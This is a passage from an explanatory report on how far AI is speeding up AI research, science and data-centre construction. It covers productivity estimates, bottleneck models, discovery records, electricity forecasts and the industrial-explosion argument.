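Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, AI progress would speed up by much less. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI assistance does not increase. Part of the growth in capability also comes from training models with more computing power, and that part would continue even if researchers became no more productive.

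Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that can be used to convert a rise in researchers' productivity, roughly, into faster algorithmic progress. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has grown an estimated three- to tenfold a year. If a company spends its budget efficiently, a 1% rise in an input that makes up a third of the cost raises research effort by about a third of 1%. A 12-fold rise in researchers' productivity then multiplies research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. If k is 1, algorithms improve 2.3 times as fast, while training compute grows at the same rate as before.

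| Gain in researchers' productivity | Gain in research effort | Overall acceleration if algorithms had improved 3-fold a year | Overall acceleration if algorithms had improved 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 12-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.5 | 1.8 |

On these assumptions, the 12-fold figure implies an acceleration a little below METR's estimate, and the fourfold figure implies one well below it. The actual acceleration would be smaller than these figures imply if researchers cannot do much more without more experiments, and larger if AI also helps them design better experiments.

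### Why self-reports mislead

A trial that METR ran in early 2025 shows how badly people can judge their own productivity. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI.

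The trial is weak evidence about today's models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many developers now refused to work without AI or withheld the tasks on which it would help most. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, but these figures were again self-reported.

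The developers in the first trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's 12-fold figure to 8-fold, so the trial does not show that the reported gains are imaginary. But Anthropic's staff may be overestimating by more, since they have to compare their work with a way of working that many of them have given up. METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

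The meaning of such a number is not obvious. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict reading of the earlier fourfold claim, in which Anthropic would be just as well off if it had no AI assistance but its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely. A researcher who produces four times as many charts might honestly report a fourfold gain but fall far short of this definition.

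### Code volume and AI-led research

Records of code output do not rely on engineers' assessments of their own productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

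METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, given standard economic assumptions and new code that is as good and concise as the old. In a simple case where coding accounts for a third of research, in the same sense that salaries might account for a third of costs, eight times as much code doubles output (the cube root of 8 is 2). Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. AI can easily write more lines than a task needs, and the gain shrinks quickly if much of the extra code is padding or tests that nobody would have bothered to write before.

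In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work.

A 26% share would have a modest direct effect. If the work Claude led took no human time and everything else went at its old pace, the company would finish the same research about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. Claude also assists with the rest, so the total effect could be larger. But if Claude's 26% includes many minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its contribution to progress is smaller than its share of the work. The rise over six months is more striking than the level, provided the models rated the work the same way throughout.

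### Whether the acceleration will continue

METR's results fit both the version of the model in which growth keeps rising and the version in which it jumps and then fades. The case for further acceleration depends largely on AI taking over more of the research process. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. If AI can increasingly choose what to investigate as well as do the investigating, the need for human judgement will slow research less.

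Better models can also speed up AI development by bringing in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power to train and run the next models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It presumably found the models useful, since it diverted so much scarce computing power to them, but this does not show how much faster its research became.

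*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) considers what would happen if the acceleration compounds. A naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. This assumes that the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, which the rough 9% and 15% figures do not settle.

The computing power needed for experiments is an obstacle to AI speeding up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. A thousand AI researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for computing power to test them. An attempt to estimate how well extra labour can replace computing power was inconclusive. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in larger models, so faster research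 may make little difference until developers have the computing power to train those models.

AI may also run out of easy improvements. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power used by that process to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would be fast while AI was making these reductions and would then slow down, a pattern the paper calls a growth spurt. Similarly, code that already uses its hardware at 50% of the maximum can become at most twice as efficient.

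The paper also describes a narrower acceleration as more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI helps researchers most with easily checked problems, such as making code run faster, and progress on those may be enough for AI to keep speeding up its own development, even if models improve much more slowly at other work. Anthropic's benchmark scores could then keep accelerating without a similar acceleration in the economy. The paper suggests that narrow progress could still spill over into other work, for example if an AI that was only trying to raise its benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

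## How far AI speeds up science

AI research is easier to speed up than most sciences because its experiments run on computers. A chemist has to make compounds, and a doctor running a trial has to wait to see whether patients recover. How far AI speeds up science as a whole therefore depends on how much of research is thinking, and on whether extra thinking can make up for slow experiments.

### A century of progress in a decade

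In their 2025 Forethought paper, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a detailed case for a very large speed-up in science. They start from estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, doubling roughly every 18 years, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, doubling about every 11 weeks. They measure AI research effort by how many human researchers could do the same work remotely. Each year, additional chips for running models multiply it by 2.5, and efficiency gains that let the same chips run more copies multiply it by ten.

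This growth hardly affects the total while AI does little of the world's research, but it matters a great deal once AI reaches parity, the point at which AI systems together can do as much research thinking as all human researchers. Forethought considers parity fairly likely within ten or twenty years. The decade of fast progress would begin soon after that, perhaps a few years later.

To convert effort into progress, the paper applies the model from the previous section to technology in the whole economy:

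growth rate of technology = α S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here S is research effort, which the previous section called R, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75, which replaces k, is assumed, while 2.4, which replaces b, is estimated from historical data. Doubling the effort speeds up progress by 68%. Doubling the level of technology makes further progress about five times slower unless effort rises too. If effort grows 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

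Making a century of progress in a decade means progressing ten times as fast. The rate of progress scales with effort to the power of 0.75, so effort would first have to jump 21.5-fold. Easy ideas would also run out faster, so effort would then have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, or 29-fold over ten years. Altogether, effort would have to rise about 620-fold, equivalent to almost doubling every year.

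Forethought's conservative scenario easily exceeds this. In it, AI reaches parity only after a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from growing, and AI never improves itself in a self-sustaining loop. Developers still double the computing power for running models each year and make the models 2.5 times as efficient. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, and Forethought's calculation gives more than 300 years' worth of progress. The conclusion doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, but it does require a 1,000-fold increase in computing power for running models.

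### The bottleneck objection

The usual objection is that the slow parts of research will hold back the rest. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which they first used to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people do with AI. If AI speeds up a share p of the work s-fold and the rest stays at its old pace, then:

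speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 60% of a project ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 2.2 times as fast. Even if that 60% took no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
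| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A tenfold speed-up requires that at most 10% of the work stay at its old speed, and at exactly 10%, AI would have to do the rest instantly. If 5% stayed at its old speed, AI would have to do the rest 19 times as fast.

Steps other than laboratory experiments can also limit the speed of science. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, the limit is the share of a task that is new enough to need human judgement. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that physical, economic and legal friction will be the main limit on AI scientists. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory illustrates how such limits combine by imagining a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to narrow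 them to 40. The programme picks six to make, but the instrument's schedule has room for only two, however many compositions the agents propose.

DeBardeleben accepts that capable AI should also get better at choosing which two to test, but reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

Forethought replies that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. If half of all fields went 20 times as fast and the other half did not speed up, the average pace would be 10.5 times the old one. If instead every project needed both kinds of work in equal amounts, one after the other, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of only 1.9 times. The reply works to the extent that fields can advance separately, and it allows for a century in which mathematics advances quickly and medicine barely improves. The paper also notes that a fast-improving sector can shrink as a share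 of the economy, which makes the simple average misleading.

The other main reply is that abundant AI thinking would make experiments more productive. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories and eventually to staff them with robots.

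MacAskill and Moorhouse quantify this by replacing S in their model with C^0.7 P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. If P does not grow, C has to rise roughly 7,000-fold over the decade instead of 620-fold. They allow for a 10,000-fold rise, which is still far less than the ten-million-fold rise in their conservative scenario.

This version of the model largely assumes that the objection is wrong. With these exponents, increasing the amount of thinking a thousandfold always has the same effect as increasing every input 126-fold, even if nobody builds another laboratory. Amdahl's formula assumes instead that thinking cannot replace the slow part at all. History gives little evidence for choosing between these assumptions, because the amount of thinking per laboratory has never grown a thousandfold.

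A footnote in the Forethought paper considers a less favourable model, in which researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6% by the end of the decade. Growth over the decade averages about seven times the old rate, which gives some 70 years of progress. This estimate doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and the paper concedes that on this model its case "no longer seems clear". The argument is therefore weakest in its assumption about how much progress extra thinking produces. The amount of thinking matters less, because in the main model it could be a thousand times smaller than in the conservative scenario and still give a century of progress in a decade.

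### What has sped up so far

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR searched public records of discoveries for signs of acceleration. They plotted every series they could find and checked whether each one became steeper around January 2026. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might exploit.

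| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The low share for Microsoft may mean that few people record how they found a flaw, or that the company searched harder by every method. The additional discoveries matter less on average than the earlier ones. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities across all software rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%. Attackers may still catch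 up, since they often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

METR found some acceleration in mathematics but had trouble measuring it. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint site arXiv in July 2026, up from 377 in January, but the number of papers doesn't show how many discoveries were made. In 2026, AI had also helped solve all or part of three problems from mathematicians' lists of important open problems, which METR called weak evidence.

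The evidence has since become much stronger. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company wrote the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In October, according to DeBardeleben, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts of results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

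DeBardeleben also describes a table of records for a mathematical puzzle, which asks how large a network can be given limits on the number of connections at each point and the number of steps between any two points. By 7 October 2026, people had set 192 new records that year, in 80 of the table's 126 entries. The increase coincided with the arrival of AI systems suited to such searches, though this does not prove that AI caused it.

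METR saw no clear change across seven series in optimisation, which covers work such as making programs faster or compressing data further. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained an average of about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. AI set one of the records, cutting the time to train a small image classifier by about 23%, but that improvement was not unusually large by past standards. The overall result puzzled Cunningham and Rush, because AI companies often announce efficiency gains that their own models have found.

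Secrecy could explain part of the difference, since a company that learns to train models more cheaply has good reason not to tell its competitors. METR also suggests that people may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on other problems, or that some problems suit AI better. The explanation matters for forecasts because more spending could soon speed up a neglected field but would do less for one where the easy gains have already been made.

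### Papers and the range of ideas

Scientists use AI widely, at least for writing. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) reports the 90% figure for papers published in December 2025. The number of papers and the results in them have changed much less.

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined arXiv papers from many fields. The annual number of AI papers has more than quadrupled in recent years, while output in other fields has accelerated only slightly. Papers do not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Established authors now appear on more papers each year, but output per author is roughly flat when the credit for each paper is divided among its coauthors.

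Brand also had GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs from these papers. If mathematicians were using AI to check their work before posting it, errors that AI can catch should have become rarer. The error rate was, if anything, higher in 2025 than in earlier years. Slow adoption of AI could explain this. These comparisons of proofs stop before the surge in combinatorics papers in 2026, so they do not contradict METR's results.

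AI might also narrow the range of ideas that scientists pursue. Brand compared the abstracts of about 380,000 papers and found that they had been growing more alike since 2015, long before ChatGPT's release. Only computational linguistics showed a sudden change after the release. Brand thinks this happened because so many of its researchers began to study large language models, not because AI made their thinking more uniform.

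The risk may be greater when AI generates the hypotheses itself. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues, who let an AI system build a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the system kept adding concepts and connections but moved no further from its starting point. A thousand copies of the same model might likewise explore one region of ideas thoroughly, and the growth in research effort would overstate the growth in new ideas.

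More encouragingly, *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) found that research using both AI and supercomputers was much more likely to be highly novel and highly influential. This is a correlation, and groups that can get supercomputer time may have done better work anyway.

### How quickly a result can be checked

Research has sped up most in fields where a computer can check the answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had been working on with Claude since 6 October. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read.

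Lean checks proofs with a small core program that tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of that core in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in about three. People still had to confirm that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof did not assume its conclusion. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the day after its release.

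Understanding the proof will take much longer. The mathematician James Maynard said that nobody fully understands it yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true. But mathematicians also hope to find ideas in the proof that they can use elsewhere, and how soon they can do so depends on how fast people can learn those ideas.

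Computer-generated protein designs can only be confirmed in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes a test in which GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, most of them relevant to disease. Specialised biology models supplied the sequences of chemical building blocks and helped choose which candidates to make. A partner laboratory tested 322 candidates, and 35 (about 11%) bound to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that the number of successes per target ranged from one to 18.

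The 11% rate is hard to compare with other results, including the higher rates reported in an earlier study of a specialised model, because rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs beforehand and what they count as binding. A rate of 11% is enough for some purposes, since a laboratory that can test hundreds of candidates needs only a few to work. But binding is an early step. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*, points out that a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does. Before anyone could use such a protein as a drug, researchers would have to find out what biological effects it has, how stable it is and whether it also binds to other things.

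Medicine is slower still, because the decisive test is whether patients get better. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with four years of laboratory work and eight of clinical trials and approval. If AI made the laboratory work ten times as fast, the total would fall only to 8.4 years. AI could help more by choosing better drug candidates. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so if AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, though each would still take years to reach patients.

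Some of the delay is administrative, and governments could reduce it without AI. Forethought gives the example of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. The US regulator's advisory committee met almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly in part because the law requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

### Where a forecast from mathematics applies

Progress in mathematics is the best guide to progress in fields where all the work, from the question to the final check, can be done on a computer. These include much of theoretical computer science and the search for software flaws. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that, in engineering at AI companies, agents finished projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify.

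However, having results that are easy to check does not guarantee a speed-up. Anyone can measure whether a chess program has improved or a file has become smaller, yet METR saw no acceleration in chess programs or file compression. Forecasters should therefore also ask how much room for improvement remains and whether anyone is funding the search for improvements.

In biology and materials science, a forecast based on AI's progress in mathematics can apply to one stage of the work, proposing new proteins or compounds. AI may soon propose them faster than anyone can make them, and the pace would then depend on how quickly laboratories can test them. In clinical medicine, the forecast is of little use for predicting when new treatments will arrive, and past trial durations and failure rates are a better starting point.

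All this assumes that AI's mathematical ability transfers to other kinds of thinking. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. If so, AI would fall short of Forethought's parity even with unlimited laboratories, because research also involves judging which questions are worth asking and whether a strange result is a discovery or an error caused by a faulty instrument.

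## How chips, power and construction limit the pace

Faster research needs more computers. In Forethought's conservative scenario, for example, the computing power that runs AI models grows a thousandfold over a decade. AI progress therefore depends partly on how quickly manufacturers can make the chips and developers can build data centres to house them and find the electricity to run them.

### From investment decision to operation

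Building a large data centre starts with financing it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025. It expected a further 75% rise in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in March that companies paid for much of this from operating cash flow and had started issuing bonds to cover the rest.

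The company also has to order chips. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), forecasts that yearly shipments of AI chips will grow from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. The chips need a special type of fast memory, which the IEA expects to be in short supply until at least the end of 2027.

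Meanwhile, the developer finds a site, gets permits and starts building. It also asks the local utility for a grid connection, which may require a new high-voltage line, large transformers and more power stations. Quartz (2026) describes these as separate delays that run in parallel. In Texas, large customers waiting for a connection had requested about 410 gigawatts (GW) by April 2026, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. One gigawatt can supply about 750,000 US homes.

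Equipment is scarce too. Simple Thread's *The Equipment Doesn’t Wait for the Approval* puts worldwide gas turbine orders at 110 GW and manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that some makers of switchgear, which isolates electrical faults, have almost nothing left to sell before 2029. One utility now buys its equipment five years ahead, according to Balaraman's *US power companies face long waits for transformers amid data center surge* (2026). The build times in this table come from Epoch AI's satellite and permit data, as reported in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

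| Step | Recent lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Orders extend 6 months to 2 years ahead | Smith and colleagues |
| Building a gigawatt-scale site | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | GlobeSt |
| Large transformers (US) | 2.5 to 3 years on average, up to 5 for the biggest | The Next Web, Balaraman |
| New combined-cycle gas plant | 5 years, up from 3.5 in 2023 | Simple Thread |
| 100-megawatt grid connection in Northern Virginia | 7 years on average | Electrical Contractor |
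| New transmission line | About 10 years | Quartz |

Because these steps overlap, the longest one sets the opening date. If the building takes two years and the power connection takes five, finishing the building a year early doesn't bring the opening forward. Power is usually the slowest step, especially if the site needs a new transmission line. Fortune (2026) reported that data centre companies typically ask for power within two years, but US power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating.

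TechRadar's *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* reports that a 1.3 GW campus for Oracle in Wisconsin may not get full power until April 2029, although two of its four buildings were already enclosed by September 2026. The transmission company had applied for permission to build the power line a year earlier, but then changed the project and filed 564 more documents. The regulator closed the case without a decision, and the company had to apply again.

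Data centre delays are common. Of 110 projects due to open in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online.

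Some developers avoid the grid queue by burning gas on site. The IEA calculates that they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand to keep the supply reliable, and they face the same turbine shortage as other buyers. Developers can also use less power when the grid is busiest. According to *Out of Thin Air*, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the US grid could take 76 GW of new demand if those customers cut their use by 0.25% over the year, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power.

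### Why capability can grow while construction lags

AI can keep improving when a data centre is late, because developers also get more out of the chips they already have. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level was falling about threefold a year. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, added roughly another threefold gain a year. Physical training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year, so the three combined increased "effective" compute about 40-fold a year.

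If construction stopped and training compute stayed flat, effective compute would still grow ninefold a year from the other two sources. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 59% of the previous pace. If the time horizon grew in step with effective compute, its doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 220. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers need computing power to find and test better algorithms.

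The IEA found that running models has also become more efficient, with the energy used per AI task recently falling at least tenfold a year. But people keep moving to more demanding uses, and reasoning or agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. A shortage of data centres might therefore limit how many people can use the best models before it limits how capable those models are.

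### Forecasts of electricity demand

Forecasters measure data centres' yearly electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh would supply about 85,000 US homes for a year. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, published its forecast in *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026).

| Forecast | Area | Data centre demand in 2030 | Share of electricity | Main input |
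|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | World | 950 TWh, up from 485 in 2025 | About 3% | Market trends and bottlenecks |
| EPRI, February 2026 | US | 380–790 TWh | 9–17% | Share of planned projects that open |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | US | 649 TWh (521–843), up from 192 in 2024 | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) | Chip and server shipments |

EPRI's range depends on how many projects get built. In its low scenario, most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning are running by 2030. In its high scenario, every project in those two groups is running by then, along with 30% of those in early planning.

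Smith and colleagues start from the number of chips sold, so their forecast of power use has different uncertainties. It is most sensitive to how heavily AI servers are loaded when answering users. Raising both these servers' average utilisation and their idle power from 20% to 30% increases the forecast by 21%. Installing 15% fewer AI chips cuts it by 11%, and retiring chips after four years instead of five cuts it by 9%. The forecast does not include a shortage of grid power, which could make actual use lower.

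The IEA's world forecast and the Berkeley Lab forecast for the US are hard to reconcile. If both were right, the rest of the world would use only about 300 TWh in 2030, compared with roughly 220 TWh in 2024. The IEA's 2025 forecast for the US was about 430 TWh, and Smith and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to different assumptions about chip shipments. Shipments are uncertain beyond the two years that orders cover. Analysts have cut their forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half, but they have raised their revenue forecasts because each chip is more powerful and expensive.

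Connection queues are a poor guide to demand. Smith and colleagues' central forecast implies about 148 GW of grid connections for all US data centres in 2030, assuming they use half their connection capacity on average. The Texas queue alone is nearly three times as large. EPRI warns that announced capacity does not predict peak demand, because many projects never open and the rest take several years to fill up.

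EPRI attributes 15% to 25% of data centres' electricity use to AI, which would be roughly 70 to 120 TWh if the share is similar worldwide. Achieving Forethought's thousandfold increase by running more of today's chips would take two to four times the electricity the world is expected to use in 2030, so much of the increase would have to come from more efficient hardware.

### The 1999 forecast that went wrong

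In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, which Mills and Lovins (1999) reprint in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of US electricity, and that all computers and chips used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade. They gave no calculation for the rise from 13% to half, but noted that web traffic was doubling every three months.

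Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, checked the underlying report item by item.

| Equipment | Mills's estimate | Corrected estimate | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers at major web companies | 72 TWh | 5.5 TWh | Gave ordinary mainframes the power use of a supercomputer |
| Web servers | 52 TWh | 2.1 TWh | Counted websites as servers, though one server hosts many sites |
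| Telephone exchanges | 43 TWh | 4.8 TWh | Assumed exchanges far larger than most are |
| Office PCs | 44 TWh | 7.2 TWh | Assumed 1,000 watts for a typical PC and its accessories |
| Home PCs | 31 TWh | 5 TWh | Same, with too many hours of use |

Mills's total was about eight times too high. A fuller study by Berkeley Lab (2001) then found that office and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity, or 3% including telephone switching and the energy used to make computers and chips. A PC with a monitor drew 135 watts. Jonathan Koomey, who led the work, complained in a Berkeley Lab report that the original claim had become conventional wisdom despite the rebuttals. By 2010, data centres used about 2% of US electricity, according to Trellis.

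Forecasters have also underestimated demand. In 2016, Berkeley Lab projected that data centre electricity demand would stay flat, according to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, but it later found that data centres were using 4.4% of US electricity by 2023.

Huber and Mills misjudged how much electricity computers were already using, as well as how much they would use in future. Today's forecasters have a much better starting point, since EPRI and Smith et al. both estimate that US data centres used between 177 and 192 TWh in 2024. Their forecasts for 2030 still differ by a factor of about two. It is also still easy to mistake a data centre's maximum capacity for its normal demand, as Mills did with computers.

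### The industrial explosion

People still do most of the work of building data centres and power stations. Some researchers expect that AI could eventually direct robots to build factories that make more robots. They call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

*The industrial explosion* describes a stage before robot factories in which AI directs human workers. Its guess is that better instructions could double output, better-run companies could triple it, and moving more people into manual jobs could double it again, for about a tenfold increase. The robot factories that follow could copy themselves about once a year.

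*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates a similar doubling time from US government data. Input-output tables record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and companion tables list their equipment and buildings. In the model, Binder replaces the human workers with robots and computers, then calculates how fast the system could grow by using its output to make more of itself. The growth rate depends on how long the machines take to produce their own replacements, including the steel, electricity and parts that go into them.

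People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, because extra factories would have no workers. An automated economy could reinvest nearly everything, and Binder finds that if it did, its output would double roughly every year. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months.

Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but Binder's estimate is still well under two years. A mine that takes three years to open does not prevent yearly doubling, though companies would have to plan for eight times the current demand when they start digging. Raw materials make little difference, since mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Energy matters more, because replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. The tables do not treat land as a limit,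 because industries do not manufacture it.

Yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of robots and factories. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production currently doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. Supplies of precision gears limit humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. In Binder's scenario, robot production reaches tens of millions a year within a few years of AI becoming able to do any human job, which it cannot do yet.

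Law is the hardest limit to estimate. Binder argues that rules would slow the build-out but not stop it, because it would move to places that allowed it, and those places would become much richer. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder says that roughly yearly doubling is possible even under heavy regulation. EPRI reports that data-centre developers are moving to new states in search of power, land and faster permits, which offers some support for Binder's argument. But the Wisconsin case suggests that a single power line can hold up a project for years, and a robot economy would need far more approvals than a data centre.

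### Investors and local consent

Investors can slow construction well before any physical limit does. The IEA considers data centre spending too large for companies to fund alone, so its pace depends on what lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn. It also depends on the wider economy and how easily companies can borrow. Fortune reported in March that analysts expected growth in the largest developers' capital spending to slow in 2026 for the first time since 2023, to 58% of the previous year's growth. This was partly because Google and Meta had chosen grid power over independent power plants, so slower spending growth does not always mean investors have lost confidence.

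Falling share prices do not necessarily stop a project that is already funded. They matter more for companies that borrow heavily, such as Oracle, and for projects that have not yet raised money. Given the build times above, even a lasting fall might barely affect the computing power available in 2027 but greatly reduce it by 2029.

Residents near proposed sites can also block projects. Many worry about electricity bills, and the IEA finds that these worries are justified in some places. New demand can raise prices where supply is tight, because it requires new power stations. If the grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs. Other customers may also have to pay for idle equipment if utilities build for data centres that open late or never open.

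Wilden (2026) reports in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* that, after the midterms, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data centre capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is more than the 148 GW of connections that Smith and colleagues' forecast implies for all US data centres in 2030. Developers were unlikely to build all the planned capacity anyway, so even if opponents stopped every project at risk, the loss would be much smaller than 191 GW.

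### What infrastructure shows before capability tests can

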